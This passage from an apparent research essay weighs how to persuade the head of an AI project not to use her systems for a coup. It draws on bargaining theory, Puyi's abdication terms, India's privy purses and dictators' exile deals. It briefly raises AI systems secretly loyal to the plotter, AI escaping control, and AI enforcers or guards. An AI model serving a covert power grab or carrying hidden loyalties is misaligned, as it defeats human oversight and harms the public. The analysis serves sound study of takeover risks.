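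A plotter wants a permanent share, since a fortune that expires in 19 years is worth little to someone who hopes to live for thousands. If her share is tiny, such as a billionth of everything, the world could grant it permanently and leave the rest open to later decisions. It could not do the same for a state whose share is proportional to its population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, and a permanent grant of that size would settle a large part of the future at once.

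### The terms a contract must settle

A contract with a power-holder has to specify what the share consists of. Income is the simplest share to provide, but also the easiest to cut off. It is also hard to define when prices are changing fast, which is why Plan A ties its dividend to computing power. A share of computing power itself would let the holder run her own AI workers and research, but could also help her try again to take over. The other side might insist on inspecting how she used it, much as the United States and China inspect each other's data centres in Plan A. Territory would leave her less dependent on continued payments, because she could live off it and perhaps defend it, but it is also the kind of share most likely to have other people living in it.

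Life extension may matter more to an old ruler than any of these. Bostrom and colleagues think that technology could free people from death by ageing not long after superintelligence arrives. People who care a lot about their own survival might therefore judge a plan mainly by whether it is fast enough to save them, and find a slow, careful transition less attractive. Xi Jinping will turn 87 in 2040 and Vladimir Putin 88. A contract could promise such people early access to each new treatment and provide for research on ageing to move faster than other uses of AI. This would take little from everyone else, because a treatment is largely information, which one person can use without leaving less for others. But if everyone will get the treatment anyway, it's not much of a reward, and it matters mainly as something a plotter would lose if her coup failed.

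She will also want legal immunity, and the contract has to specify which acts and which courts it covers. A promise not to prosecute her for plotting a coup is very different from immunity for future acts inside her territory, which would leave her free to treat the people there as she likes.

Inheritance matters less to someone who may never die, but such a person could still die in an accident, and some rulers want a dynasty. The contract could let a holder's heirs keep the share, return it to common ownership at her death, or pass on only the wealth and not any authority over people. It must also specify whether a copy of her mind counts as an heir. Commenters on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* worry that people could clone themselves to claim more than their due, and the essay's author suggests treating all of a person's clones as one owner. A ban on sales would also prevent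 one holder from buying up the others' shares and becoming a danger again, and a satiable holder would lose little from it.

### People who would live inside the share

The most serious moral objection concerns what the holder would be allowed to do inside her share. A share small enough for the rest of the world to give up easily, such as one billionth of the reachable stars, could still support about 10²⁶ human lives on the figures from the previous section. That is roughly a million billion times as many people as have ever lived. If the holder rules her share without limits, the rest of the world will have secured its own freedom by giving up the freedom of the people who live there, who had no say in the bargain.

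One critic of Plan A objected in 2026 to any deal that would let China do as it liked with its fraction of the universe, because a dictator might gain arbitrary power over as many as 10⁵² future people as China's settlements spread. That figure far exceeds Bostrom and colleagues' estimate for all the reachable stars because it includes AI systems and other minds that need far fewer resources than a biological human. The critic thinks the deal would be wrong even if most of these lives were worth living. He accepts that dictators might not use their resources efficiently enough to do the worst possible harm.

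The optimistic argument about secure rulers gives little reassurance when many people hold shares. Suppose each holder has a 5 percent chance, which is within the optimist's own range, of being someone whom no amount of safety or good advice would improve. If 25 people received unrestricted shares and their characters were independent, there would be a 72 percent chance that at least one was such a person. With a million holders, this would be practically certain.

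The obvious reply is to attach conditions to the shares. Plan A's epilogue gives everyone universal rights and forbids slavery and torture, but acknowledges that drawing the exact boundaries might take serious thought even for superintelligent AI. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* suggests adding a right to leave, and says that a ban on brainwashing would be harder to write. A right to leave is also limited, because someone born two million light-years away may not know that there is anywhere else to go, and would need a ship. Nearby shares are much easier to supervise, and most selfish people would prefer them.

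Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea from Plan A's material on space. Every craft that leaves the solar system would have to carry a guard AI, which would remain more powerful than anything else in the resulting settlement. The guard would stop the inhabitants from seizing other people's resources, endangering the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale, and would otherwise leave them to govern themselves. It has to be present in the settlement because neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to learn of an abuse. A faulty guard would be a ruler nobody could challenge, so Forethought would probably oppose the idea unless someone could guarantee that the guards would enforce only this narrow code.

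Such a code would prevent the worst cases, but it is too narrow to answer the whole objection. A holder could obey it and still censor everything her subjects read, require them to worship her, and raise their children to think this is normal. Her subjects would also need rights to information, to a fair trial and to leave, and a guard that watched for much more than torture. But the more the guard has to judge, the harder it is to design one that everybody can trust.

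Some participants in the *AI 2040* discussion think time would solve much of the problem. One would be surprised if dogmatic settlers kept the same doctrine for more than a few thousand years, and points out that religious toleration has worked better than most alternatives to religious war. Another replies that believers could ask their AI systems to keep them faithful, and that the practice might spread as people competed to prove their loyalty. This possibility seems more worrying where one person controls every AI system in the territory, since she can prevent the changes in doctrine that the first view depends on.

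How much the conditions would put off a power-holder depends on why she wants power. Suppose that the project head has satiable preferences, but that a fraction w of the value of a successful coup comes from being able to do as she pleases with other people. A settlement that protects those people can't give her this part. With p as her chance of success, and k as the share that would half satisfy her other wants, the smallest acceptable share becomes

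s = k·p/(1 − w − p)

If unlimited rule makes up 5 percent of what she wants (w = 5 percent) and she has a 70 percent chance of success, the conditions raise the smallest share she would accept by only a fifth. If her chance is 90 percent, they double that share from 9k to 18k, which is still about two billionths of everything. But no share is large enough once w reaches her chance of failure, which is 10 percent in the second case.

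Someone who wants comfort, safety and a long life would therefore give up little by accepting the conditions. She could live in a palace run by machines, provided that the machines can't suffer, and never need a subject. Someone who wants to be worshipped or obeyed would have to give up the most. The rest of the world might reasonably let negotiations with her fail and rely on other ways of stopping her, because the only offer she would accept gives her control over other people. A power-holder who intends to treat people well loses little by agreeing to a ban on torture and a right to leave, so a refusal is a reason to doubt her intentions.

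Conditions are harder to add when the power-holder is a state. A private holder can take a share that contains no people, whereas China already governs about 1.4 billion. In MacAskill's bargain, respect for China's sovereignty is part of what the United States offers, so any rule about how China treats its own citizens would withdraw some of that offer. Negotiators might get further by attaching the rights to new settlements in space, because no government rules those places yet and no leader would have to give up power they already have.

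## Whether a promise to someone who gives up power can be trusted

The head of the AI project can ask for good terms because she controls the systems, but the settlement requires her to hand them over. After that, the government no longer has to fear her, and it will keep paying only if it wants to or if someone else can make it. She can foresee this, so she may turn down a settlement that she and the government would both prefer to a coup.

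A ruler who gives up power in return for a promised payment has no independent court to enforce the deal, because the state that owes the payment also runs the courts and the police. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argues that this lack of enforcement is a large part of why countries keep bad rulers and bad policies. The Coase theorem holds that people with clear property rights and no obstacles to bargaining will agree on whichever arrangement produces the most, regardless of who owned what at first. By that reasoning, the citizens of a badly run country should pay their ruler to leave, since they would gain more than he would lose.

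Acemoglu models a ruler who sets taxes after the citizens have already invested. Because he can then take everything, the citizens put their effort into less productive work that he can't tax, and he ends up with only the income from natural resources. Everyone would do better if he stepped down in return for a yearly payment slightly larger than that income, and both sides would sign such a contract if someone could enforce it. Without enforcement, the citizens decide each year whether to pay a former ruler who can no longer hurt them, and they do best by paying him nothing.

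Even an enormous surplus may not be enough to produce a deal. By Acemoglu's figures, income per head in South Korea was about ten times the North's by the end of the twentieth century. A small part of that difference would have made every member of the northern leadership rich. Acemoglu thinks these leaders knew how much their system harmed the population and kept it because it served them better than the alternative. Some of them may also have believed in it or enjoyed ruling, so we can't attribute their choice entirely to the commitment problem.

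Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, find a similar pattern in the spread of railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany 5,856, while the Russian empire had 501 and the Habsburg empire 1,357. Industrialisation threatened landowners' incomes in all these countries. British and German landowners expected to keep enough political power to protect their interests, and they let industry grow. The Russian and Austrian elites feared losing power, and nobody could credibly promise to compensate them afterwards, so they obstructed industrialisation. Acemoglu and Robinson call this explanation speculative, and the countries differed in many other ways. If it is right, powerful people will accept losing income much more readily than losing the power to protect what they have left.

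### How much power a person can safely give up

Neither side has to be dishonest for a deal to fail like this. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise of peace. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often punish a cheat later, but a gunslinger who has been shot in the back can't retaliate. The project head would be in much the same position after handing over her systems.

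Fearon also explains why a weakening state may attack a growing one that has no plans to attack it. The weakening state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. Better information wouldn't remove this fear, because in his model both sides already understand each other perfectly. The problem therefore differs from the plotter's overconfidence, which evidence about failed coups might correct.

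Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power a bargain can survive. Suppose that fighting would destroy a fraction d of everything at stake, and that waiting would reduce one side's chance of winning by Δ. If both sides are patient and value each unit of resources equally, the weakening side does better to fight at once when

Δ > d/(1 − d)

If fighting would destroy a fifth of what both sides want, a deal can hold only if the shift is no more than 25 percentage points. The project head's chance would drop by 70 points, from 70 percent to zero. On these assumptions, she would fight unless fighting destroyed more than 41 percent of what both sides want.

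A person with satiable preferences needs much less from the peace than Powell's states do, so she could accept a larger loss of power. But she still needs something to stop the government from taking her small share.

### What a small doubt does to the price

Let q be the probability that the other side keeps its promise (the earlier calculation called it r), and suppose again that a broken promise would leave her no better off than a failed coup. The satiable power-holder should accept a share s only if q·u(s) is at least p, her chance of taking over. The smallest acceptable share is then

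s = k·p/(q − p)

where k is the share that would half satisfy her, one ten-billionth of everything. As before, no share is enough if q is no larger than p.

With a 99 percent chance of success and complete trust in the promise, she would settle for about 40 of the 4 billion reachable galaxies. At those odds, if she has even a 1 percent doubt about the promise, she should refuse any offer. With a 90 percent chance of success, a 5 percent doubt doubles the share she needs, and a 9 percent doubt multiplies it by ten. The logarithmic power-holder from the earlier examples, who also has a 90 percent chance, would raise her demand from 1 percent of everything to about 9 percent if she had a 5 percent doubt.

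These results overstate the value of a coup by assuming that a successful usurper never loses power. If she has a 90 percent chance of taking over and then an 80 percent chance of staying in control, her chance of keeping power is 72 percent. She should then accept a promise she thinks has only an 80 percent chance of being kept, for the same nine times k that she would have wanted from a perfectly reliable government if her takeover were permanent. Making a usurper's future less secure can therefore help the settlement as much as making the promise more secure.

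Life-extending medicine makes the offer attractive, but it also makes the promise harder to keep, because successive governments have many more chances to break it over a longer life. If the risk of confiscation is 1 percent each year, the promise has only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. Someone who hoped to live for a thousand years and wanted to expect payment for 95 percent of them would need an annual risk of about one in 10,000.

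### A ruler who promises to share later

The same problem arises when the power-holder keeps control and promises to be generous afterwards. In Acemoglu's model, a ruler may honour a promise to take only part of what people produce, because he wants them to keep producing it. He compares seizing everything once with collecting a moderate tax every year. The most productive arrangement survives only if

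1 − β ≤ g

Here β is the value he puts on next year's income relative to this year's, and g is the yearly gain from cooperation as a fraction of the output he would be tempted to seize. A ruler with a β of 0.95 needs a gain of at least 5 percent. If he also has a 10 percent chance each year of losing power to a rival, he needs 14.5 percent, because he may not be there to enjoy the later taxes.

This gives some support to the optimistic view that secure rulers behave better. But the model's ruler restrains himself because he needs the citizens' work. Once machines do all the work, he loses nothing when people stop investing. For him g is zero, and if he even slightly prefers income now to income later, he has no material reason to keep his word. He might still keep it out of kindness or because he fears an uprising, but AI weakens that fear too.

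States have the same difficulty with one another. In the bargain MacAskill describes, the United States would share the benefits of superintelligence with China, but by the time the benefits arrived, China might have no way to collect its share. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to this situation and finds a significant risk that a state would attack a competitor before the competitor developed superintelligence.

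A promise to share later is more credible if the leader gives away some power now. Fearon points out that a rising state can have good reason to hand over part of the source of its new strength, since this may prevent an attack. Under a practice called compensation, European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make matching gains. Acemoglu similarly interprets the coming of democracy as a way for rich elites to commit themselves to future redistribution. An AI company that meant to share its wealth could let outsiders control some of its computing power today, which would bind it more tightly than a pledge to share future profits.

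### The Qing court's allowance

China's last imperial dynasty gave up power in 1912 under a contract much like the project head's. The Qing court was losing a revolution, but Yuan Shikai, the general negotiating for it, wanted to become president of the new republic, and the revolutionaries wanted the dynasty gone as soon as possible. According to the Hong Kong educational site Chiculture, both therefore guaranteed the court favourable terms. Schlager Group's *Articles Providing for the Favorable Treatment of the Great Ching Emperor* records that Empress Dowager Longyu announced the terms on 12 February on behalf of the child emperor, Puyi.

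Puyi would keep his title and attendants. The republic would treat him with the ceremony due to a foreign monarch and pay him four million taels of silver a year. He could stay in the Forbidden City for the time being and would later move to the Summer Palace. *China's Peace Terms* (1912), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion, added that the republic would supply a bodyguard and respect his private property. The republic, which owed Puyi these benefits, was also their guarantor.

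Neither side kept to the terms for long. Exploring Chinese History's *The Articles of Favorable Treatment* notes that most provisions were never fully honoured. The court stayed in the Forbidden City, and in July 1917 a monarchist general put Puyi back on the throne for twelve days. This restoration gave republicans reason to see the allowance as dangerous as well as expensive.

The arrangement ended in November 1924, soon after the warlord Feng Yuxiang seized Beijing. According to a newspaper account translated in Beijing Postcards' *The End Of Imperial China*, Feng sent 500 armed soldiers into the palace with new terms and gave Puyi until three o'clock that afternoon to accept them. The terms abolished his title and cut his allowance from four million silver dollars to half a million. He left the palace the same day.

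Yuan, who had made the promise to the emperor, died in 1916. By 1924 no one in power owed their position to the bargain, and Feng had never promised the emperor anything. The settlement had also left Puyi with enough prestige to worry a new government but no force to protect himself. He later accepted protection from Japan, which made him the nominal ruler of its puppet state in Manchuria.

The republicans got a quick abdication and paid less than they had promised. Puyi stayed in his palace for twelve years and left it alive. Russia's imperial family, which gave up the throne in 1917 without any comparable settlement, was dead the following year. So a promise that everyone expects to fail eventually can still be worth accepting if the alternative is bad enough. Such a promise would be much less attractive to someone with a 70 percent chance of ruling the country.

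### The incomes of India's princes

India's princes had a stronger contract. At independence in 1947 they ruled more than 500 states, which they signed over to the new country in return for yearly tax-free incomes called privy purses. The constitution of 1950 guaranteed the payments and charged them directly to the treasury, so parliament didn't have to approve them each year. The purses ranged from millions of rupees for the ruler of Hyderabad to less than 200 rupees for the most minor chief. Their total cost fell from about 58 million rupees a year at first to about 48 million by 1970, partly because some purses shrank when an heir took over.

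Indira Gandhi's government tried to abolish the princes' privy purses in 1970. Its constitutional amendment passed the lower house but fell short of the required two-thirds in the upper house by a fraction of a vote. The president then withdrew recognition from all the princes by executive order, which would have ended the purses anyway. The Supreme Court struck down the order that December. Gandhi called an early election, won about two-thirds of the seats in the lower house, and passed a new amendment in December 1971 that abolished the purses.

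The constitutional guarantee lasted almost 22 years, blocked one attempt at repeal and forced the government to win an election before trying again. But when a large enough majority can amend a constitution, its guarantees last only until such a majority wants to end them, and a few hundred princes had little chance of outvoting the rest of India.

The purses cost well under 1 percent of the central government's budget. Gandhi's party objected mainly to the principle of paying people for having been born to rule, and some princes had also become active in opposition politics. This counts against the idea that a billionth of everything would be too small for anyone to bother taking back. A future government might hardly notice the cost of the project head's fortune and still object to rewarding a woman who had planned a coup.

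Many Indian princes kept their palaces and land after the government abolished their privy purses in 1971, though taxes and limits on landholding reduced their estates. Confiscating ordinary property would have alarmed every other owner, whereas only the princes received purses. The project head might therefore be safer with shares and land held under the same law as everyone else's than with a special allowance.

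Two broken promises can't show how often such promises fail, and some have lasted much longer. George III surrendered the income from the crown's estates in 1760 in return for a fixed annual payment, and British monarchs still receive public money under a later version of that arrangement. They also kept the crown and with it a place in government, which neither Puyi nor the princes had.

### Several guarantors

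*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, gives some reason to think that better means of commitment help. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to bind themselves, even when they had to redistribute political power to use them. But the players could rely on the experimenter to enforce the rules, so the result supports the theory without showing where an enforcer would come from outside the laboratory.

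An outside state could promise to shelter the power-holder or to punish a government that cheated her, but it could change its mind, as Nigeria did when it gave up Liberia's exiled former president Charles Taylor. For a person with satiable preferences, several unreliable guarantors can be much better than one. Suppose five guarantors each hold a billionth of everything for her, and each has a 50 percent chance of keeping its promise. If they act independently, she has a 97 percent chance of receiving at least one share. The package is worth more than 92 percent as much to her as owning everything, so it beats a coup with a 90 percent chance of success. A single guarantor with the same 50 percent chance of keeping its promise could not make her an acceptable offer, however large the share.

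The calculation depends on the five failing independently. If one country gained a decisive lead in AI, it could force all five to give up what they held, and five promises would be worth no more than one. Outside guarantees are therefore most useful while several countries or companies still have comparable systems. They also work only if the shares consist of things the guarantors hold, such as computing power, land or money, and not distant galaxies that none of them can reach.

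### Keeping some power back

The project head could also keep enough power to do more damage than a government would gain by cheating her. Her share is so small that she wouldn't need much. If confiscating her fortune would gain the government a billionth of its resources, she would only need to be able to do slightly more damage than that. The British and German landowners show that people may accept large changes when they keep some means of defending themselves.

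It is hard to give someone who surrenders power a weapon that she can use only for defence. A stock of computing power or a well-guarded island might work. A veto over the country's main AI systems would be far too much, since she could use it to demand a larger share every year. India's experience suggests that she should allow for governments that would accept large losses to uphold a principle.

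Mutual deterrence is also expensive to maintain. Powell describes a second way for peace to fail, in which one side decides that a war would cost less than guarding against the other forever. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A government that had to watch the project head's island for centuries might also decide that war would cost less, even if it had signed the settlement in good faith.

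### Payment in stages

She could hand over her systems piece by piece and receive part of the payment each time. If the government missed a payment, she would stop, having lost only a little of her power. Powell's analysis supports this approach under certain conditions. He discusses one of Fearon's later models, in which two states bargain over territory that also affects their military strength. They never fight if each small concession shifts the balance only slightly, but they may fight if one piece of land, such as a mountain pass, shifts it suddenly.

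If the project head handed over control in ten equal steps, her chance of success would fall by 7 percentage points each time. By Powell's formula, a deal could hold at each step if fighting would destroy more than about 6.5 percent of what was at stake, compared with 41 percent for a single handover. Real systems may not divide so evenly, because one model might do most of the work, and whoever controlled it would control everything. The government also can't easily tell whether she has kept a copy.

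The last stage is the hardest because after it she has nothing left to withhold, so by then she needs to have received most of what she wants. Benefits that a government can't easily take back, such as ten years of comfort or a treatment that has already cured a disease, suit this better than an allowance or a pardon, which it can cancel. Suppose the benefits she had already received were worth half as much to her as owning everything, even if the government then broke its word. With a 90 percent chance of success and 85 percent confidence in the promise, she would accept a total of 33 times k, or about 13 galaxies. Without those early benefits, she would refuse any offer at those odds.

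Giving the power-holder her share early shifts the risk to those who promised it. She could take the benefits and then keep the last of her systems, or hand over systems that are secretly loyal to her. Each stage of the handover would therefore need an inspection that both sides trusted, and the inspection might still miss a secret loyalty.

### Constitutions and courts

A constitutional guarantee slows a government that wants to break its promise, as it did in India, and gives an independent court something to enforce. It could be made harder to repeal than the privy purses were, for example by requiring two votes with an election between them, or the consent of most of the country's regions. Every such rule also makes it harder for voters to change the guarantee, even though they may have good reasons to. Courts can also strike down a promise, as some did when they annulled amnesties for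 past crimes.

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), count the ability to make credible commitments among the strengths of democracy. They have in mind a promise to redistribute wealth peacefully, which gives the poor less reason to revolt. The poor have many votes to defend that promise, but a former power-holder has only one, so democracy protects her mainly through general rules that many other people also want to keep, such as property law and the right to a fair trial.

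### Contracts enforced by AI

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligence could enable "iron-clad contracts", which would let people trade without trusting one another. In a modest version, an AI system would hold the assets, check that each side had done its part and release the payments on time. A stronger version would control enough force to stop a government from confiscating the assets. Such a system could in principle keep the same promise for a thousand years, because it would not die in office like Yuan Shikai or need to win an election like Gandhi.

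An enforcer strong enough to hold both sides to a deal would also make other kinds of bargain possible. Powell shows that two rivals who want something indivisible could avoid a fight by drawing lots, with each side's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning the fight. The usual obstacle is that the loser can refuse to accept the result, which such an enforcer would prevent.

An enforcer has to be stronger than the party it restrains. If it can only freeze accounts and announce that the government has cheated, the government can ignore it. But if the enforcer can defeat the army, whoever can change its instructions controls the country, which is the same power the project head was meant to give up under the settlement.

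If the government trains the enforcer, the project head has to believe that no later government will retrain it. If her own engineers train it, the government has to worry that it is secretly loyal to her. They could build it together and require both sides' consent for any change, but this would give her a permanent veto over repairs to the most powerful system in the country. If they made changes impossible, nobody could correct mistakes, including errors in how the system interprets the contract. A council of several countries might hold the power to change the system, with long notice before any change took effect. The project head would then have to trust the council, which is probably safer than trusting one government, but she would still be relying on a political promise.

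Timing makes this harder because the enforcer has to work before she gives up her systems. If her best chance of a coup comes while researchers still can't verify what an AI system will do, she and the government need another arrangement for that period. They might manage a short truce with staged payments and outside inspectors, since a two-year promise is much easier to believe than a thousand-year one. But if she expects to lose her lead during the truce, she faces Powell's problem again and may prefer to act at once.

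A device that makes promises binding can make threats binding too. MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether all sides would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented extortion, or whether such a system would be stable. So the two sides would also have to decide which commitments the enforcer should refuse to carry out.

### Whether present property survives

Even an honest promise is worth little if the legal system behind it disappears. The optimistic case is that the institutions of an AI-rich world would grow out of present ones. The people directing the change would include officials, investors and company heads who already own a great deal, and they would have little reason to abolish property while so much else was changing. Goldstein and Salib add that markets would still be useful. Prices reveal information about what people want that they could not simply report to a central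 planner, and owners who can trade tend to move resources towards their most valuable uses.

This is a better argument for the survival of markets than for the survival of any particular fortune, because a country can keep markets and still replace the people who own things. Goldstein and Salib take comfort in the fact that early winners don't stay on top. Rockefeller and Carnegie built huge positions in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today, and the American government broke up Standard Oil. Such changes are less reassuring to a retired plotter who wants a guaranteed share for thousands of years than to people who fear permanent inequality, although a plotter whose wants can be satisfied could lose most of a large fortune and hardly mind.

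Big technological changes have also helped new elites displace old ones, as industrialists did to landed aristocrats. If a small committee ended up controlling the strongest AI systems, its members would decide which older claims to honour, and shareholders outside the committee would depend on their goodwill. Claims in space currently have even less backing, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate any part of space, and no government can grant titles it has no right to hold.

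Only some of these dangers should affect the project head's decision. If AI escaped everyone's control, she would lose what she had whether she had accepted the offer or seized power in a coup, so a 30 percent chance of that disaster reduces p and q by the same proportion and leaves her smallest acceptable share unchanged. The danger that a new ruling group would cancel other people's property should affect her decision, because she would lead that group if her coup succeeded. The less she trusts property in general to survive, the more reason she has to try to take control herself. To make its offer believable, a government would therefore have to convince her that ordinary owners, with no special treaty or AI systems of their own, would still have their property after the transition.

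## What happened when dictators were offered exile

A ruler who steps down and stays in his country depends on his successors to leave him alone. Exile has long been a way around this problem, because the ruler moves to a country his successors don't control. Dictators have had many such offers, and their responses are the closest thing to a test of whether a comfortable retirement can persuade a powerful person to give up power.

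### What exile gives and takes away

*The Justice Dilemma* (2020), a book by the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric, opens with one of the most comfortable exiles, that of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin. By 1979 Amin had presided over the killing of some 300,000 people, and rebels and Tanzanian troops were closing in on his capital. He flew to Libya and later settled in a villa in Saudi Arabia, where he would swim at one hotel, have a massage at a second and eat lunch at a third.

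An exile deal gives a ruler physical safety, a host country and usually the use of whatever money he took with him. He loses his office immediately and may never return home. The host often expects him to stay out of politics. Saudi Arabia banned Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali from political activity when he fled there in 2011, and he died there eight years later.

Most exiles do better than Ben Ali. In *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* (2022), Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa traced 91 leaders who went into exile after political upheavals between 1970 and 2014. Assassins killed only two of them abroad. About a third faced prosecution at home, and about a third moved to another host country. Fifty-eight percent went home after an average of six and a half years, most of them with the home government's permission.

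Many exiled leaders also kept some of their power. Almost half influenced politics at home from abroad, for example by negotiating with the new government or directing supporters, and a quarter still led their parties. *Life after exile* (Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa, 2025) concludes that most exiled leaders return home and resume power. That seems too strong, since fewer than half of the 91 leaders in the 2022 version held public office again. But a deal may remove a ruler for only a few years, and *I'll Be Back?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2023) argues that exiled rulers can destabilise the countries they left.

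The choice of host matters because an exiled ruler depends on a foreign government instead of his successors. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2017), in *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?*, collected the destinations of all dictators who had gone into exile since 1946. Fifty-two countries had taken at least one, and the United States, Britain, Russia, Argentina and France had each taken at least five. Most exiles from developing countries went to the former colonial power, and exiles generally avoided democracies unless the democracy was a powerful ally. This makes sense if they wanted lasting protection, because a democratic government has to answer to its courts and to voters who may dislike having a dictator as a neighbour.

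Yahya Jammeh, who ruled the Gambia for 22 years, received unusually strong guarantees. After he lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave, the West African regional bloc ECOWAS threatened to remove him by force. In January 2017 he flew to Equatorial Guinea, a dictatorship that is not a member of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations jointly promised to respect his security and rights. They also promised not to punish any country that took him in, which addressed the danger that outsiders would pressure his host. In December 2024, however, ECOWAS approved a special court to try crimes committed under his rule, which began to make the promise look less secure.

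### Foreign courts and the decline of exile

Exile became harder after 1998 for rulers who had presided over atrocities. That year, governments signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet. Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, found that such rulers had previously gone into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders, but have since been only about a sixth as likely to do so.

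Krcmaric's *The Price of Justice* (2014), an early conference draft of the study, covers every year that each national leader held power between 1960 and 2010, about 7,500 observations in all. A leader counts as culpable from the year in which his government began a campaign that deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants. Krcmaric estimated each leader's chance of going into exile in a given year, allowing for the intensity of any armed conflict, attempts to overthrow the government, closeness to the West in United Nations votes, and democracy. Before 1998, culpability made no detectable difference to that chance. Afterwards, culpable leaders were about a seventh as likely as other leaders to go into exile, a slightly smaller fraction than in the published article.

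The size of the effect is very uncertain because few leaders go into exile in any period. The draft's estimate and standard error imply that a culpable leader's odds of leaving after 1998 were between 1.5 and 43 times lower than another leader's. The finding that the two groups diverged is therefore safer to rely on than the figure of six.

Whether foreign courts caused the divergence is harder to establish, but Krcmaric has two good pieces of evidence that they did. First, the exile rate for other leaders hardly changed, so a general decline in exile can't explain the result. Second, he used a statistical test to find the year in which culpable leaders' behaviour changed most, and the result was 1997, the last year before Pinochet's arrest.

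The end of the Cold War is the main rival explanation, since the superpowers then had less reason to shelter former clients. Krcmaric looked separately at the years from 1989 to 1997 and found no significant gap between the groups. This counts somewhat against the Cold War explanation, but so few leaders went into exile in those nine years that he could easily have missed a real gap.

Another difficulty is that the data record who left, not who received an offer. A culpable leader may stay because he distrusts his would-be host, or because no country will take him. The threat of prosecution in foreign courts could cause either, but only the distrustful leader would refuse an offer. Kubota and colleagues also found no sign that leaders who went into exile after the late 1990s had better human rights records than earlier exiles. This only weakly contradicts Krcmaric, because they looked only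 at leaders who left and used a general five-point scale of repression instead of a count of mass killings. The threat of prosecution probably did make culpable rulers less willing or less able to leave, but nobody knows by how much.

In his book, Krcmaric estimates that civil wars have been half as likely to end when a culpable leader was in power, and that leaders have been less than a sixth as likely to begin mass killings as they were before 1998. If he is right, the threat of prosecution discourages atrocities but makes it harder to remove leaders who commit them anyway.

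A would-be usurper who hasn't yet hurt anyone is in a much better position to make a deal than one who has. Many countries would be willing to shelter the head of the AI project today. If she tried to take over and thousands of people died, most of those countries would no longer accept her, and she would have a strong reason to fight to the end. This is another argument for making the offer early.

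### Marcos, Taylor and Assad

Ferdinand Marcos had ruled the Philippines for twenty years when he claimed victory in a rigged election in February 1986. Huge crowds filled the streets of Manila, and part of the army changed sides. Marcos asked an American senator close to President Reagan whether he could stay on and share power. The senator advised him to "cut and cut cleanly", and the United States flew him to Hawaii. As Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch note, the Americans wanted to avoid a massive crackdown on the protesters, and they succeeded.

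Marcos was safe in Hawaii but lost access to much of his money. The United States had rescued him from the crowds but had never promised to protect his fortune. Customs officers impounded the cash and jewellery he had brought, and Switzerland froze his bank accounts within a month. In 1988 a grand jury in New York indicted him and his wife for racketeering. He died the next year, before standing trial. His family regained the presidency in 2022, when Filipinos elected his son.

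Charles Taylor's bargain in Liberia turned out much worse for him. In June 2003, while he was at peace talks in Ghana, a United Nations-backed court for neighbouring Sierra Leone announced that it had indicted him for his part in that country's civil war. Rebels were attacking his capital. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, offered him a home and said publicly that he would not hand Taylor over to an international court. Taylor resigned in August and moved to a villa in Calabar, Nigeria. Liberia's warring parties signed a peace agreement a week later.

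Obasanjo kept his word for less than three years. According to Krcmaric's draft, human rights groups and Western governments, including some that had helped arrange the exile, pressed Nigeria to give Taylor up. President George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until Nigeria did. Liberia's newly elected president asked for Taylor in March 2006, and Nigeria agreed. Taylor fled, and border guards caught him near Cameroon. In 2012 the court convicted him of aiding war crimes and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

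According to Krcmaric, hosts break such promises because a former ruler has almost nothing to offer them, so even slight pressure can outweigh the benefit of protecting him. The indictment also made Taylor risky to host from the start. His exile brought an earlier end to Liberia's war, and his victims eventually saw him convicted. Much of the harm fell on later dictators, who now found any promise of exile harder to believe, and on the people who lived under them.

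Syria's Bashar al-Assad is the hardest case to classify. According to Krcmaric's book, Assad seemed open to leaving under the right conditions when rebels pushed towards Damascus in December 2012. He stayed, and ruled for another twelve years in a war that killed around half a million people. In late 2024, a rebel offensive crossed the country in less than two weeks. Assad flew to Russia on 8 December, and the government there gave him asylum.

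By then he had nothing left to trade. He didn't arrange a transfer of power, and many of his officers learned from others that he had gone. His flight was a rescue by an ally, not a successful buy-off. It shows that a ruler with a terrible record can still find a host if the host doesn't mind foreign disapproval. The ICC had issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin himself in 2023. According to the political science site Good Authority, Russia has also sheltered Ukraine's Viktor Yanukovych since his overthrow in 2014, and Kyrgyzstan's Askar Akayev lived there for 16 years.

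This refuge may have encouraged Assad to keep fighting. If he knew that Russia would take him at the last moment, holding on was much less dangerous for him than for Gaddafi. An offer that stays open after a gamble has failed makes the gamble more attractive, as does the leniency towards failed plotters discussed earlier. People who want a settlement should therefore let their best terms expire, if the power-holder believes in the deadline.

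### Saddam Hussein, Gaddafi and Maduro

In early 2003 several governments tried to prevent an American invasion of Iraq by persuading Saddam Hussein to leave. The United Arab Emirates proposed that he go into exile within two weeks in return for immunity. On 17 March, President Bush gave him and his sons 48 hours to leave. Saddam refused, and the invasion began on 20 March. American soldiers found him hiding underground that December, and an Iraqi government hanged him in 2006.

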